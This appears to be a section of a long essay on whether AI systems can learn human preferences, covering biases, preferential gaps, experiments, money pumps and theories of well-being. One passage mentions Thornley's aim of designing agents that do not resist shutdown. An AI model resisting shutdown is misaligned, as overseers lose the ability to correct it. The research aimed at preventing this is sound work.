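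Assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out an anti-rational Clara. Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Suppose that at midnight Clara keeps looking at her phone for another hour. She gains 3 units from the hour but loses 5 from being tired the next day. A robot that allowed only for random mistakes would conclude, after enough nights, that she values the hour more than the sleep. A better model might include present bias, which is giving less weight to everything that isn't immediate. If Clara halves the value of anything later, the tiredness counts as a loss of only 2.5 at midnight, so she stays up. At noon, both the phone and the tiredness are still to come, so she halves both, compares 1.5 with 2.5, and plans an early night.

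Clara's noon plans and midnight behaviour fit this model well. They fit equally well with a model in which she makes no errors, and at noon cares most about sleep but at midnight cares most about her phone. Calling the midnight choice a mistake means deciding that her noon plans represent her better. Most people would probably agree, but this is a normative assumption.

Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that infer a person's preferences along with particular biases of this kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these models depend on a list of biases, and that any bias missing from the list will distort the result. Rohin Shah and colleagues have proposed learning the biases from data as well, but that brings back the original difficulty unless something limits which biases the machine can infer.

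Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the limit could come from resource rationality, the hypothesis that people make good use of limited time and brainpower, and that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A machine using this hypothesis would expect errors where thinking takes a lot of time or effort, and would give more weight to decisions made after longer thought. If Clara bought the first insurance policy she saw but accepted a job after a month's consideration, the machine would treat the job as better evidence of her preferences.

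The cost of thinking can't rule out the contrived explanations by itself, since an anti-rational person need not think any longer than a rational one. If the approach does rule them out, it is because it also assumes that people use their thinking time to pursue their own goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are open about this assumption and count it as an advantage, because it treats people as rational creatures who make mistakes. They claim only that the approach "may avoid" the problem.

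Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted a related idea, that biases are efficient solutions to the problems of our ancestors' environment. They thought it extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection has less force against a model that infers a person's present goals from present choices. But people don't always correct a mistake by thinking about it for a long time. A smoker may have thought about cigarettes for years, and resource rationality gives a machine no way to decide whether smoking the next one is a preference or a failure.

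### Preferences with gaps

Even with the right assumptions about error, we could find a person's utility function only if they had one. The axiom most in doubt is completeness, which requires that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who sometimes can do neither.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose Clara faces this choice and, after much thought, prefers neither. One way to find out whether she is indifferent is to improve one option slightly, say by adding €100 a year to her income in the secure country. If she had been indifferent, she should now prefer to move, so if she still has no preference, she was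 not indifferent.

If Clara were indifferent, u(stay) would equal u(move). The extra money makes moving better, so u(move + €100) > u(move) = u(stay). But Clara doesn't prefer moving with the extra money to staying, so no assignment of numbers fits her preferences. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they call the missing ranking a preferential gap. If the gap exists because the two options are good in ways that no common scale can compare, they call the values incommensurable.

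Someone who believes in completeness could reply that Clara does rank the options but hasn't yet worked out how she ranks them. A person who is unsure of her ranking may also not be swayed by €100. The argument therefore shows that Clara is not indifferent, but it doesn't quite show that she has no ranking to discover.

Another reply is that Clara will end up either staying or moving. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) records this as a common defence of completeness: "people, in the end, make choices". But this shows only that revealed preferences are complete. An AI meant to act on what people care about needs what *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls psychological preferences, which can still have gaps. If Clara has to choose by Friday and moves, that is poor evidence that she would trade away freedom again.

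### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Gaps in people's preferences are hard to observe because most experiments make people choose. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tested for them indirectly. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour, red or black, from one of two urns. Urn B always held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Urn A held a known mixture, which changed over 21 choices from 100 winning balls to none, in steps of five. Participants could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device then chose for them.

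Suppose someone regards urn B, the unknown urn, as equivalent to a 40% chance of winning. They should choose urn A when it offers 45% or more and urn B when urn A offers 35% or less. They can be indifferent only when urn A offers 40%, so they should use the random device at most once. Someone who can't put a single figure on urn B might use the random device for a range of urn A's chances.

Cettolin and Riedl analysed the answers of 35 people, after excluding 20 who had made plainly inferior choices in the first or last question. Of the 35, 23% never used the random device, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. In a second experiment, a guaranteed €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90% of participants used the device at most once. Repeated use therefore had something to do with urn B's unknown odds and was probably not carelessness. A third group could win €20 from urn B instead of €15,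 and about 60% of them used the device at least twice. They used it when the chance of winning from urn A was higher than in the first experiment, which is what one would expect if they had a range of estimates for urn B's odds.

But a person with complete preferences might also use the device repeatedly, because they like to spread their bets between known and unknown odds. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version of the research, adds an experiment to separate the two explanations. Of the people whose choices had not fitted the standard models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations. This reduces the clear cases of incomplete preferences from about half of all participants to about a quarter.

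Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they didn't know which option they preferred. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it was not a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could prefer either gamble, rank them equally, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used each person's rankings, ignoring every "I don't know", to predict which gamble they would like in a new choice, and paid them accordingly.

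Of the participants, 39% said at least once that they didn't know which of two gambles they preferred, but participants gave this answer in only 2–3% of all comparisons. They also seem to have understood the difference between not knowing and ranking two gambles equally. When the researchers asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.

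To test whether the gaps came from uncertainty about the odds, Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, and 37% still reported a gap. Most of the difficulty apparently came from people's attitudes to risk. In another version, 76% reported at least one gap, but many participants lacked the information to compare the gambles because the researchers had hidden some of the payments or disguised them in long formulas.

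The 639 people also made the same comparisons without the options of ranking gambles equally or saying "I don't know". They reversed 14% of the clear preferences they had expressed when those options were available, and 95% of people reversed at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as signs of gaps in people's preferences that they don't notice. The 95% figure is weak evidence for this, because ordinary mistakes would produce it too. Someone with an independent 14% chance of making a mistake on each of 40 questions would reverse at least one answer more than 99% of the time. Reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people said they didn't know, which is stronger evidence of unnoticed gaps.

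A related experiment, *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), let people postpone choosing. For most of those who did, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. They departed from utility maximisation mainly by postponing choices, not by making choices that contradicted each other.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that gaps in people's preferences exist but are uncommon in simple experiments, so forced choices should approximate people's tastes quite well. That seems right for small sums of money, but money is the easiest case because every outcome is an amount of the same thing. The results don't show how often people lack a ranking when one option offers freedom and the other security.

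### Is it irrational to have gaps?

If the gaps in Clara's preferences were irrational, an AI might help her by filling them. The main argument that such gaps are irrational is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a version with an apple and an orange.

Suppose a man has a preferential gap between apples and oranges. He has no preference between the two, even if the apple comes with a small charge. He starts with an apple, swaps it for an orange, then swaps the orange for an apple and pays the charge. His preferences permit both swaps, but he ends up with an apple and less money, when he could have kept the first apple for nothing.

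This argument is weaker than the money pump against cyclic preferences in the first section, where the person preferred every swap and so had a reason to make it. Here, the man may stop at the orange, leaving the trader with a different fruit but no profit. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. Knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational, so if neither swap was irrational, the preferences must be at fault.

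The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the man can protect himself by refusing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. Once he has given up the free apple, he won't accept the apple with the charge. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops this defence formally, with theorems on how agents with preferential gaps can avoid strategies that leave them worse off for certain. Thornley hopes to use these gaps to design AI agents that don't resist being switched off.

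Critics object that a person who follows the rule will gradually start to act as though their preferences were complete. This is partly true, since after the first swap the man treats the orange as better than the apple with the charge. But his choices depend on what he has turned down. A man who had started with the orange and swapped it for the apple would refuse an orange with a charge. A single utility function for fruit could not predict both men's behaviour, although they have the same preferences.

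Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences would want to get rid of them. They picture such an agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, who could all gain by making a contract. Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two offers Clara receives. Heads would give her 3 units of freedom and take away 1 of security, and tails would give her 3 units of security and take away 1 of freedom. She has no preference between either offer and her present life, so she may well decline whichever one she receives. If she commits before the flip to accepting, she gains an average of 1 unit of each. Anyone who weighed the two values by a fixed exchange rate would favour the commitment, whatever the rate.

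Yet whichever way the coin lands, Clara will have a life that she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up, so it isn't obvious that refusing would be irrational. The commitment also settles only these two offers, not the other gaps in her preferences. Even a successful money pump would show only that people ought to have complete preferences, not that they do, and an AI couldn't use it to work out which way to fill a gap.

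### Promises and step-by-step rewards

Most of the methods in the last section look for a reward function. This assumes more than a utility function does, because the value of a whole course of events has to be a sum of step-by-step rewards:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such a sum has trouble expressing the value of keeping a promise. Suppose that on Monday Clara either promises to help a friend move house or says nothing, and on Saturday she either helps or stays at home. Her reward is *a* for promising, *b* for saying nothing, *c* for helping and *d* for staying at home.

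| | Helps on Saturday | Stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Promised on Monday | a + c | a + d |
| Said nothing | b + c | b + d |

Clara would rather stay at home unless she has promised to help. If she promised, helping must have the higher total, so c must be greater than d. If she said nothing, staying at home must have the higher total, so d must be greater than c. No rewards can satisfy both conditions.

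The usual solution is to include the promise in the description of Saturday's state, so that staying at home with a promise outstanding gets its own reward. This works, but the designers have to know beforehand which parts of the past will matter. Besides promises, people care about debts, apologies, and whether their lives make sense as a story. Researchers have developed more flexible tools, such as temporal logics, which can state conditions like "if she promises, she later helps", and reward machines, which track which stage a task has reached.

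A utility function over whole histories can account for promises, since it can assign any number to each of the four histories. But this freedom makes the identification problem worse. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function would give apples a higher utility than oranges. Another would give a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to everything else. This second function fits the purchases perfectly but doesn't help predict what the person wants for lunch.

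### Building a utility function instead of finding one

If behaviour isn't enough, a machine might look at how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win, and her decision fits both motives. If we could see that she stayed because she calculated from the cards that her chances were good, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If she stayed because she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, we would suspect love.

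Armstrong has since outlined a research programme based on this idea. It starts from what he calls partial preferences. When people think "I wish I were rich" or "I'd better not go down that alley, I might get mugged", they mentally compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Armstrong proposes to treat these comparisons as a person's basic preferences, and acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. To discover them, an AI would ask brief hypothetical questions, since a long interrogation could create new preferences. It would then weight each preference by its strength, extend it to new situations and add up the results.

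People also have preferences about their preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. In Armstrong's scheme, these meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of their other preferences. Suppose Clara's choice of country involves four partial preferences, and each country gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of them.

| Partial preference | Weight | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political freedom | 4 | 1 | 0 |
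| Material security | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Being near her family | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Impressing her old classmates | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7** | **8** |

Moving wins by 8 to 7. But Clara wishes she didn't care what her classmates thought. If this meta-preference reduces the weight of their opinions from 3 to 1, moving falls to 6, and she should stay. If she holds the meta-preference only weakly, and it reduces the weight to 2.5, moving still wins by 7.5 to 7.

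The result depends on how the designers measure strength and how much influence they give to meta-preferences, as Armstrong accepts. He regards the final utility function as something to construct, because he doubts that there is a true one to discover, and he hopes that different reasonable methods would all at least avoid disasters. He wants a utility function, even though people don't have one, because he expects it to remain more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself. Clara, who thought she had no ranking of the two countries, would now receive one, and she might well resent it. Armstrong notes that people are inclined to answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

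A more serious objection is that some people's higher-order preferences are terrible. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because they are friends, and thinks himself wicked for doing so. Suppose his sympathy for Jim has a weight of 5 and his respect for the law that would return Jim to his owner a weight of 3. If Huck's higher-order wish to be good, as he was taught to understand it, cuts the weight of his sympathy to 2, the synthesis will favor sending Jim back.

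Armstrong's scheme would correct preferences that rest on factual errors, and strong sympathy for others might survive a weak meta-preference against it. Neither reliably prevents a cruel utility function, since a person can be cruel without being mistaken about any fact. Armstrong says that the utility function of a bigoted or selfish person would be bigoted or selfish. He suggests removing a person's preferences for harming others when combining the utility functions of many people. That may be wise, but the reason for it comes from outside that person's own preferences.

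### Doing without a single number

The alternative is to accept that people's preferences have gaps. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to drop completeness and keep much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. A person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected value. If the functions rank two options differently, the person's preferences have a gap there.

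Suppose that Clara has reduced the weight she gives to impressing her classmates to 1 but can't say exactly how much political freedom matters to her. Any weight w from 2 to 5 seems reasonable. Staying then totals w + 3, which lies between 5 and 8, and moving totals 6, so which option is better depends on w. Now suppose she hears of a neighbouring country that is as free as her own, scores 0.6 for material security, and would let her family come with her, but wouldn't impress her classmates. Its total is w + 5, which is at least 7, so it beats both staying and moving for every w in the range. An AI could therefore recommend it without deciding how much freedom matters to her.

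AI researchers have several tools for representing preferences in this way. A vector-valued reward function keeps a separate score for each value. An interval-valued utility function gives a range instead of a number. A conditional preference network records rankings that depend on circumstances, such as a preference for walking if the weather is dry. All of them can show a designer or the user where a hard choice lies, but they sometimes make no recommendation. If the neighbouring country closed its border, the AI would need another rule for what to do, such as asking Clara or leaving things as they are. It would also need reasonably compact records, because nobody could store a comparison of every pair of possible futures.

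Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to go further and model where preferences come from. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), Julia Li observes that alignment work tends to treat preferences as concrete expressions of values. But a preference alone doesn't include the reasons for it. If Clara turns down a job, an AI can't predict whether she would accept a similar one without knowing whether she objected to the commute, the pay or the employer's business.

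Their proposal, evaluate–commensurate–decide, divides a decision into three stages. The person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as freedom, security or honesty. They then commensurate the values, weighing them against one another as far as they can in that situation, to produce a ranking that may have gaps. Finally, they decide on an action that fits the ranking reasonably well.

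The middle stage does not have to be a weighted sum. Clara might insist on a minimum of political freedom and then look for the most security among the countries that provide it. Or she might give freedom absolute priority and consider security only to break ties. She could also use one method for choosing a country and another for choosing a flat. An AI that had identified her method could explain its advice in her own terms.

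Evaluating an action also takes reasoning, not just reading off a score. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to work out the other person's goal and whether the action advanced it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may already have learned from their training text roughly how people use words like "helpful", and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of human decisions.

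Evaluate–commensurate–decide has not yet been turned from a proposal into a working system. It also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem harder in one respect, because a machine now has to infer a person's values, their way of weighing them and their errors, all from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not contain enough information, so they turn to language. What people write about their values is further evidence, though a machine would still need assumptions about when to believe them.

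## Does getting what one prefers make one's life go better?

Suppose an AI could learn everything a person prefers, including any gaps in those preferences, and bring it about. On the preference-satisfaction theory, this would be good for the person, because one outcome is better for someone than another exactly when they prefer it. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain why the theory ranks outcomes instead of counting wants. A woman who gets a good job but no bicycle is better off than if she had got the bicycle but no job, even though she gets one thing she wants either way.

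"Satisfaction" has a thin meaning here. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that on the standard view a desire counts as satisfied when the desired thing happens, even if the person feels nothing and never hears of it. (In this debate, "desire" and "preference" are nearly interchangeable.)

Much of the theory's appeal is that it lets people decide the purpose of their own lives. Harsanyi called this preference autonomy and held that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate test of what is good for them. The theory therefore doesn't require an expert to decide what makes a life good. Peter Railton argued that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Years of opera, for example, seem unlikely to benefit someone who will always find it boring. The theory can also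 explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everybody, since nearly everybody wants them.

Economists also liked the idea that welfare is getting what one prefers because it made welfare easier to measure. In 1920, A.C. Pigou held that welfare consisted of states of mind, and proposed to measure it indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated the satisfaction of those desires as welfare itself.

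### Wants about strangers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He feels for the stranger and strongly wants them to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever finding out. According to the simple theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible.

Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life. This excludes the desire about the stranger, but it also excludes the desire of a football fan who wants their team to win as intensely as they want anything in their own life. When the team wins, something good seems to have happened to the fan. The restriction may also count too many desires. Shelly Kagan's example of an irrelevant desire is wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Someone could have the same idle wish about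 the atoms in their own body, and fulfilling it would do them no more good.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* concludes from cases like these that the own-life restriction misdiagnoses the problem, and proposes that a satisfied desire benefits people only if they are aware of it. On this view, the fan who watches the match benefits, and Parfit would too if he heard that the stranger had recovered. But many people think that a husband's affair harms his wife even if she never discovers it and it changes nothing else she cares about, and an awareness requirement implies that it doesn't. A few philosophers instead accept that Parfit's life goes better when the stranger recovers, even if he never hears about it. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, reports that the problem still has no generally accepted solution.

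### A parent's choice

The theory implies that people benefit when their preferences about strangers are satisfied, which seems to do them no good, and when they sacrifice their own interests as they prefer, which seems to leave them worse off.

Maria is a surgeon with a seriously disabled young son. She could keep her job and pay for his care, work part-time, or give up surgery and look after him herself. She knows what each life would be like. In the table, u is her utility function, worked out from the gambles she would accept, and w is how good each life would be for her.

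| Option | u (choice) | w (welfare) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her post | 0 | 1 |
| Work part-time | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Give up surgery | 1 | 0.3 |

The two rankings are opposites, yet Maria has made no mistake. If asked, she would say the surgeon's life would be best for her, but she ranks the options by more than her own good. In the first section, the cautious job-seeker's utilities did not accurately measure how much better one job was than another, but they could still rank the jobs correctly. Here the order differs, so no change of scale will turn u into w. An AI that maximised u would help Maria leave the hospital, while one that maximised w would try to talk her out of it.

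The economist Amartya Sen described this possibility in his essay "Rational Fools" (1977). He distinguished sympathy, where concern for others affects one's own welfare, from commitment, where it need not. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. Someone who becomes ill from knowing about torture shows sympathy. Someone who feels no worse for knowing, but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, shows commitment. If worry about her son would make Maria miserable at work, that is sympathy, and it lowers the value of w for keeping her post. If she would be happy at work but believes she owes him her time, that is commitment, which Sen says "drives a wedge" between choice and welfare.

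A preference-satisfaction theorist seems bound to deny that what a person prefers can differ from what is good for them. Mark Overvold based an argument on this in 1980. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's own interests. But if the best outcome for someone is the one they most prefer when informed, no act can meet all three conditions. On this view, Maria would be doing herself as much good as she could.

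The theorist could exclude altruistic and moral desires. Henry Sidgwick, an early critic of the theory, considered only what a man desires "for himself". But Heathwood objects that excluding every altruistic or moral desire would miss real benefits. Devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children thrive, and people who care deeply about justice can benefit when it is done.

Another option is to add up the satisfactions and frustrations in each possible life instead of asking which life the person prefers overall. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, tests this on someone who diverts a runaway trolley towards themselves to save five others. They get the outcome they most want, but they die and lose every satisfaction they would have had later, so the theory correctly implies that the act was a sacrifice. But it gives the wrong answer for a smaller sacrifice.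 Suppose you let a friend have the last slice of pizza and crave it all evening, but never wish that you had chosen otherwise. You have lost no later satisfactions, and your preference for your friend to have the slice stays stronger than your craving, so the theory implies that you did what was best for yourself. It could imply the same about Maria if she spent decades satisfying her strongest preference.

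Heathwood's own solution distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to pursue, so whatever they freely do is what they most wanted to do. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk among country flowers when a note arrives from a depressed acquaintance. He goes to visit the acquaintance, with a sinking heart. In the behavioural sense, he most wanted to visit, but only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being, so giving up the pizza was a real loss because doing so held no appeal.

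Applied to Maria, this gives a sensible answer that depends on what she is like. Two surgeons could make the same choice and accept the same gambles, and so have the same u, even though one looks forward to the days with her son and the other goes home out of duty and misses the operating theatre. Giving up surgery might be best for the first and a heavy sacrifice for the second. Heathwood accepts that attraction is harder to measure than behaviour, but replies that ease of measurement doesn't make a theory of welfare true. That seems right, but it means his version of the theory no longer supports inferring a person's welfare from their choices.

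### Compulsive wants

Parfit also imagined offering someone an addictive drug. Every morning they will wake with a very strong desire for an injection, which he will supply for life. The injection is neither pleasant nor unpleasant and has no side effects, though going without it would soon become painful. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 5, and the person also wishes, with a strength of 3, not to be addicted. Adding up satisfactions and frustrations gives a gain of 2 a day, or 730 a year, yet few people would accept the offer.

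Parfit concluded that the theory should count only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug. Social scientists often measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that the view behind this practice is indistinguishable from the global version of the desire theory.

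But global preferences reintroduce the problem of self-sacrifice, because Maria's global preference is to look after her son. Heathwood notes that adding up desires gives the right result in the trolley case and the wrong one in the addict case, while global preferences do the reverse. Some people, and presumably all animals, never form a view of their lives as a whole, yet their lives can go well or badly. The global preference is also not always the wiser one, since someone with a severe religious upbringing may wish to be rid of innocent pleasures they enjoy every day.

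Global preferences can also contradict one another. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an immensely long life in which each day holds a few small pleasures, and prefers the fifty years. Heathwood builds a chain of lives between the two. Each life is twice as long as the one before, but each of its years is about 95% as good. At every step the longer life looks better, and its total value is 1.9 times as high. After 90 steps, a year is only 1% as good as at the start. Someone who prefers the longer life at every step but also prefers the first life to the last has cyclic preferences, and these cannot settle which life is better.

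The addict is less of a problem if only desires that involve genuine attraction count towards well-being. On this view, an addict who finds the injection unappealing doesn't benefit from taking it. The same is true of the philosopher Warren Quinn's imagined man, who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but no interest in hearing it. If the injection does appeal, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits, and compares it to acquiring a taste for morning coffee. This is persuasive for a harmless drug, but real addictions harm people, and a person's behaviour may not show whether any attraction remains. Heathwood cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who holds that the brain can produce "wanting" without "liking".

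Even a wise choice can go against what attracts the chooser. A smoker quits and spends a month resisting constant cravings. In the behavioural sense, he most wants not to smoke, and he gets this at every moment, but the month is dreadful. If an unrelated aneurysm killed him at the end of it, he would have been better off smoking.

### Pointless and adapted wants

John Rawls described a talented man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and well-kept lawns. Learning more facts might not change this aim. If he succeeds, the theory implies that his life goes as well as it would have if he had spent it on music or medicine and wanted that just as much.

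Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, accepts that counting grass can be good for the man if he can describe it so that others see what attracts him, which might be the calm or the pleasure of an exact total. But it is unclear why the description matters, since a man who delights in counting but explains it badly seems no worse off. Someone who still thinks the life wasted is assuming that some things are good for people whatever they want, which is the starting point of an objective-list theory. The grass-counting example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already lean towards such a theory.

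Adaptive preferences are more troubling, because they involve injustice as well as oddity. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour, distinguishes this unnoticed adjustment from a deliberate effort to be content with less. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in India who did heavier work than the men for lower pay and did not protest, because she took this to be how things were. A girl might want enough to eat, an education and a say in whom she marries, but get only the food. If she stops wanting the other two, all her remaining wants are satisfied. The theory seems to count this as a gain, even though nothing else in her life has improved.

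Part of the answer is that people don't always prefer what they accept. A woman who never asks for equal pay may still gladly take it if offered. If so, she has been making the best of bad options, and satisfying her preferences would mean giving her better options.

That does not help if she really has stopped wanting more. For such cases, the theory can compare two lives by the preferences she would have in each. Parfit's example is an evening reading *King Lear* at home. He is glad that he stayed in, but he would have been just as glad to have gone to a party if he had gone, so his actual preference can't show which evening was better. We have to compare how well each evening would satisfy the wants he would have during it. Similarly, an education might give the girl strong new interests and the means to pursue them. It would then be better for her even though she doesn't want it now.

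But this method can also favour replacing a person's wants wholesale. In another of Heathwood's cases, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. You would never see your family again, but far more of your desires would be satisfied. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you. He would refuse the offer himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational, but he leaves open what would make refusing rational.

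Yu raises the related difficulty that the theory apparently has to be neutral between satisfying a desire you have and replacing it with an equally strong one and satisfying that instead. Yu answers that people also have hidden desires, which such a replacement could frustrate. For instance, you might want your present hopes to come true without ever having put this into words. But that hidden desire could itself adapt. Appealing to genuine attraction doesn't help either, since someone with few options may become truly attached to the life she has. The restricted theories do less to answer this objection than any other standard one.

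### Comparing one person with another

In the first section, Ana's and Ben's choices did not show which of them would gain more from a favour. For a preference-satisfaction theorist this is a problem about well-being itself, because on that theory there is nothing beyond preferences to compare. Yet some comparisons are plainly true. For example, if a donor gives $5 towards mosquito nets and a child in a malarial region gets one as a result, the child can expect to gain far more than the donor loses.

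Harsanyi and Arrow tried to solve this with extended preferences, which cover whose life one leads as well as what happens in it. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish, or the reverse. If everybody shared one ranking of this kind, it would provide the missing comparisons. Harsanyi thought everybody would share one if the description of each life included the causes of that person's tastes. Broome disagreed. In his example, Olga values scholarship above money and Neil does the opposite. Upbringing may explain both attitudes, but Olga would still rather be a scholar with a scholar's upbringing than a banker with a banker's, and Neil would still prefer the banker's life.

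Greaves and Lederman prove that such disagreements can lead to a contradiction. To see how, suppose that Olga would make the more successful banker and Neil the more successful scholar. They might then rank four possible lives like this:

| Rank | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Being Neil, a scholar | Being Olga, a banker |
| 2 | Being Olga, a scholar | Being Neil, a banker |
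| 3 | Being Olga, a banker | Being Neil, a scholar |
| 4 | Being Neil, a banker | Being Olga, a scholar |

The theory has to respect each person's preferences about their own life, so Olga is better off as a scholar than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as a scholar. It should also respect what everybody agrees on. Suppose everyone, including Olga and Neil, thinks it better to be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and better to be Neil the scholar than Olga the scholar. Together these rankings form a cycle, in which Olga the scholar is better off than Olga the banker, who is better off than Neil the banker, who is better off than Neil the scholar, who is better off than Olga the scholar.

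Each solution has a drawback. If the theory overrides people's preferences about their own lives, it is no longer a preference-satisfaction theory. It could say that one life is better than another only if all rational people agree that it is. But then two lives are incomparable whenever rational people disagree about which is better, so if even one rational person thinks education is a curse, more education can never make one person better off than another. The theory could instead hold that fully rational and informed people agree about everything. But then a life is better because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational partly because they prefer better lives, so the theory doesn't explain what makes a life better.

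Greaves and Lederman leave two other approaches open. One compares people by how high each person ranks an outcome. But then the two travellers in the first section, who rank three cities identically, would by definition be equally well off in each city, even if the differences matter far more to one of them. The other approach takes it as a basic fact that one person can want something more strongly than another. This fits how people ordinarily talk, and it would suit Heathwood's theory, in which the strength of an attraction already matters. Nobody has worked it out in much detail.

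### What Russell's definition concedes

Russell's machines would satisfy preferences in a very broad sense, covering anything a person might care about, however distant. This definition can include Maria's choice, because her concern for her son is one of her preferences, and Parfit's hope for the stranger. A machine that followed it would respect Maria's decision, while one that served only her welfare would try to keep her in surgery.

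A machine that satisfies a person's preferences does not necessarily benefit her. A broader definition of preference includes more that has nothing to do with the person's own good, so the objections to the preference-satisfaction theory apply to it with more force. Russell is better understood as conceding, through his definition, that satisfying someone's preferences and benefiting them are different aims. This may matter little for an assistant with one user, since people often want help with things other than their own welfare.

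The difference between satisfying preferences and benefiting people matters more when a machine adds up the preferences of many people. Suppose an AI can give an hour of help to either Tom or Una. They would benefit equally, and each wants the hour with a strength of 10, on a scale we assume is the same for everyone. Tom has five friends who each want him to have it with a strength of 2, while Una has no friends. The total is 20 for Tom and 10 for Una, so she loses the hour because she has no friends. A planner that compared only how much Tom and Una would benefit would rank the two options equally.

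### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) return to something like Pigou's position. They deny that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, because people's preferences aren't always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. But they think economists can still learn about welfare from preferences, because when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. This evidential view fits how people ordinarily think about their own interests. They usually want something because they expect it to be good for them, and don't suppose that it is good because they want it.

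In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch divides good judgement into two parts: having true beliefs about the options and being competent to evaluate them. In one of his examples, a person drinks water laced with arsenic. She may not know about the arsenic. Or she may know and drink it anyway, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned, in which case she isn't acting for her own good. Her choice doesn't show in either case that the water was good for her.

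To tell when the conditions hold, economists need some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks they can rely on platitudes, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it, without settling which theory of well-being is true. Platitudes also help with adaptive preferences. Sen described a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who might all judge that their lives were going well. Hersch notes that ordinary ideas about hunger and subjection are enough to make us doubt their judgement.

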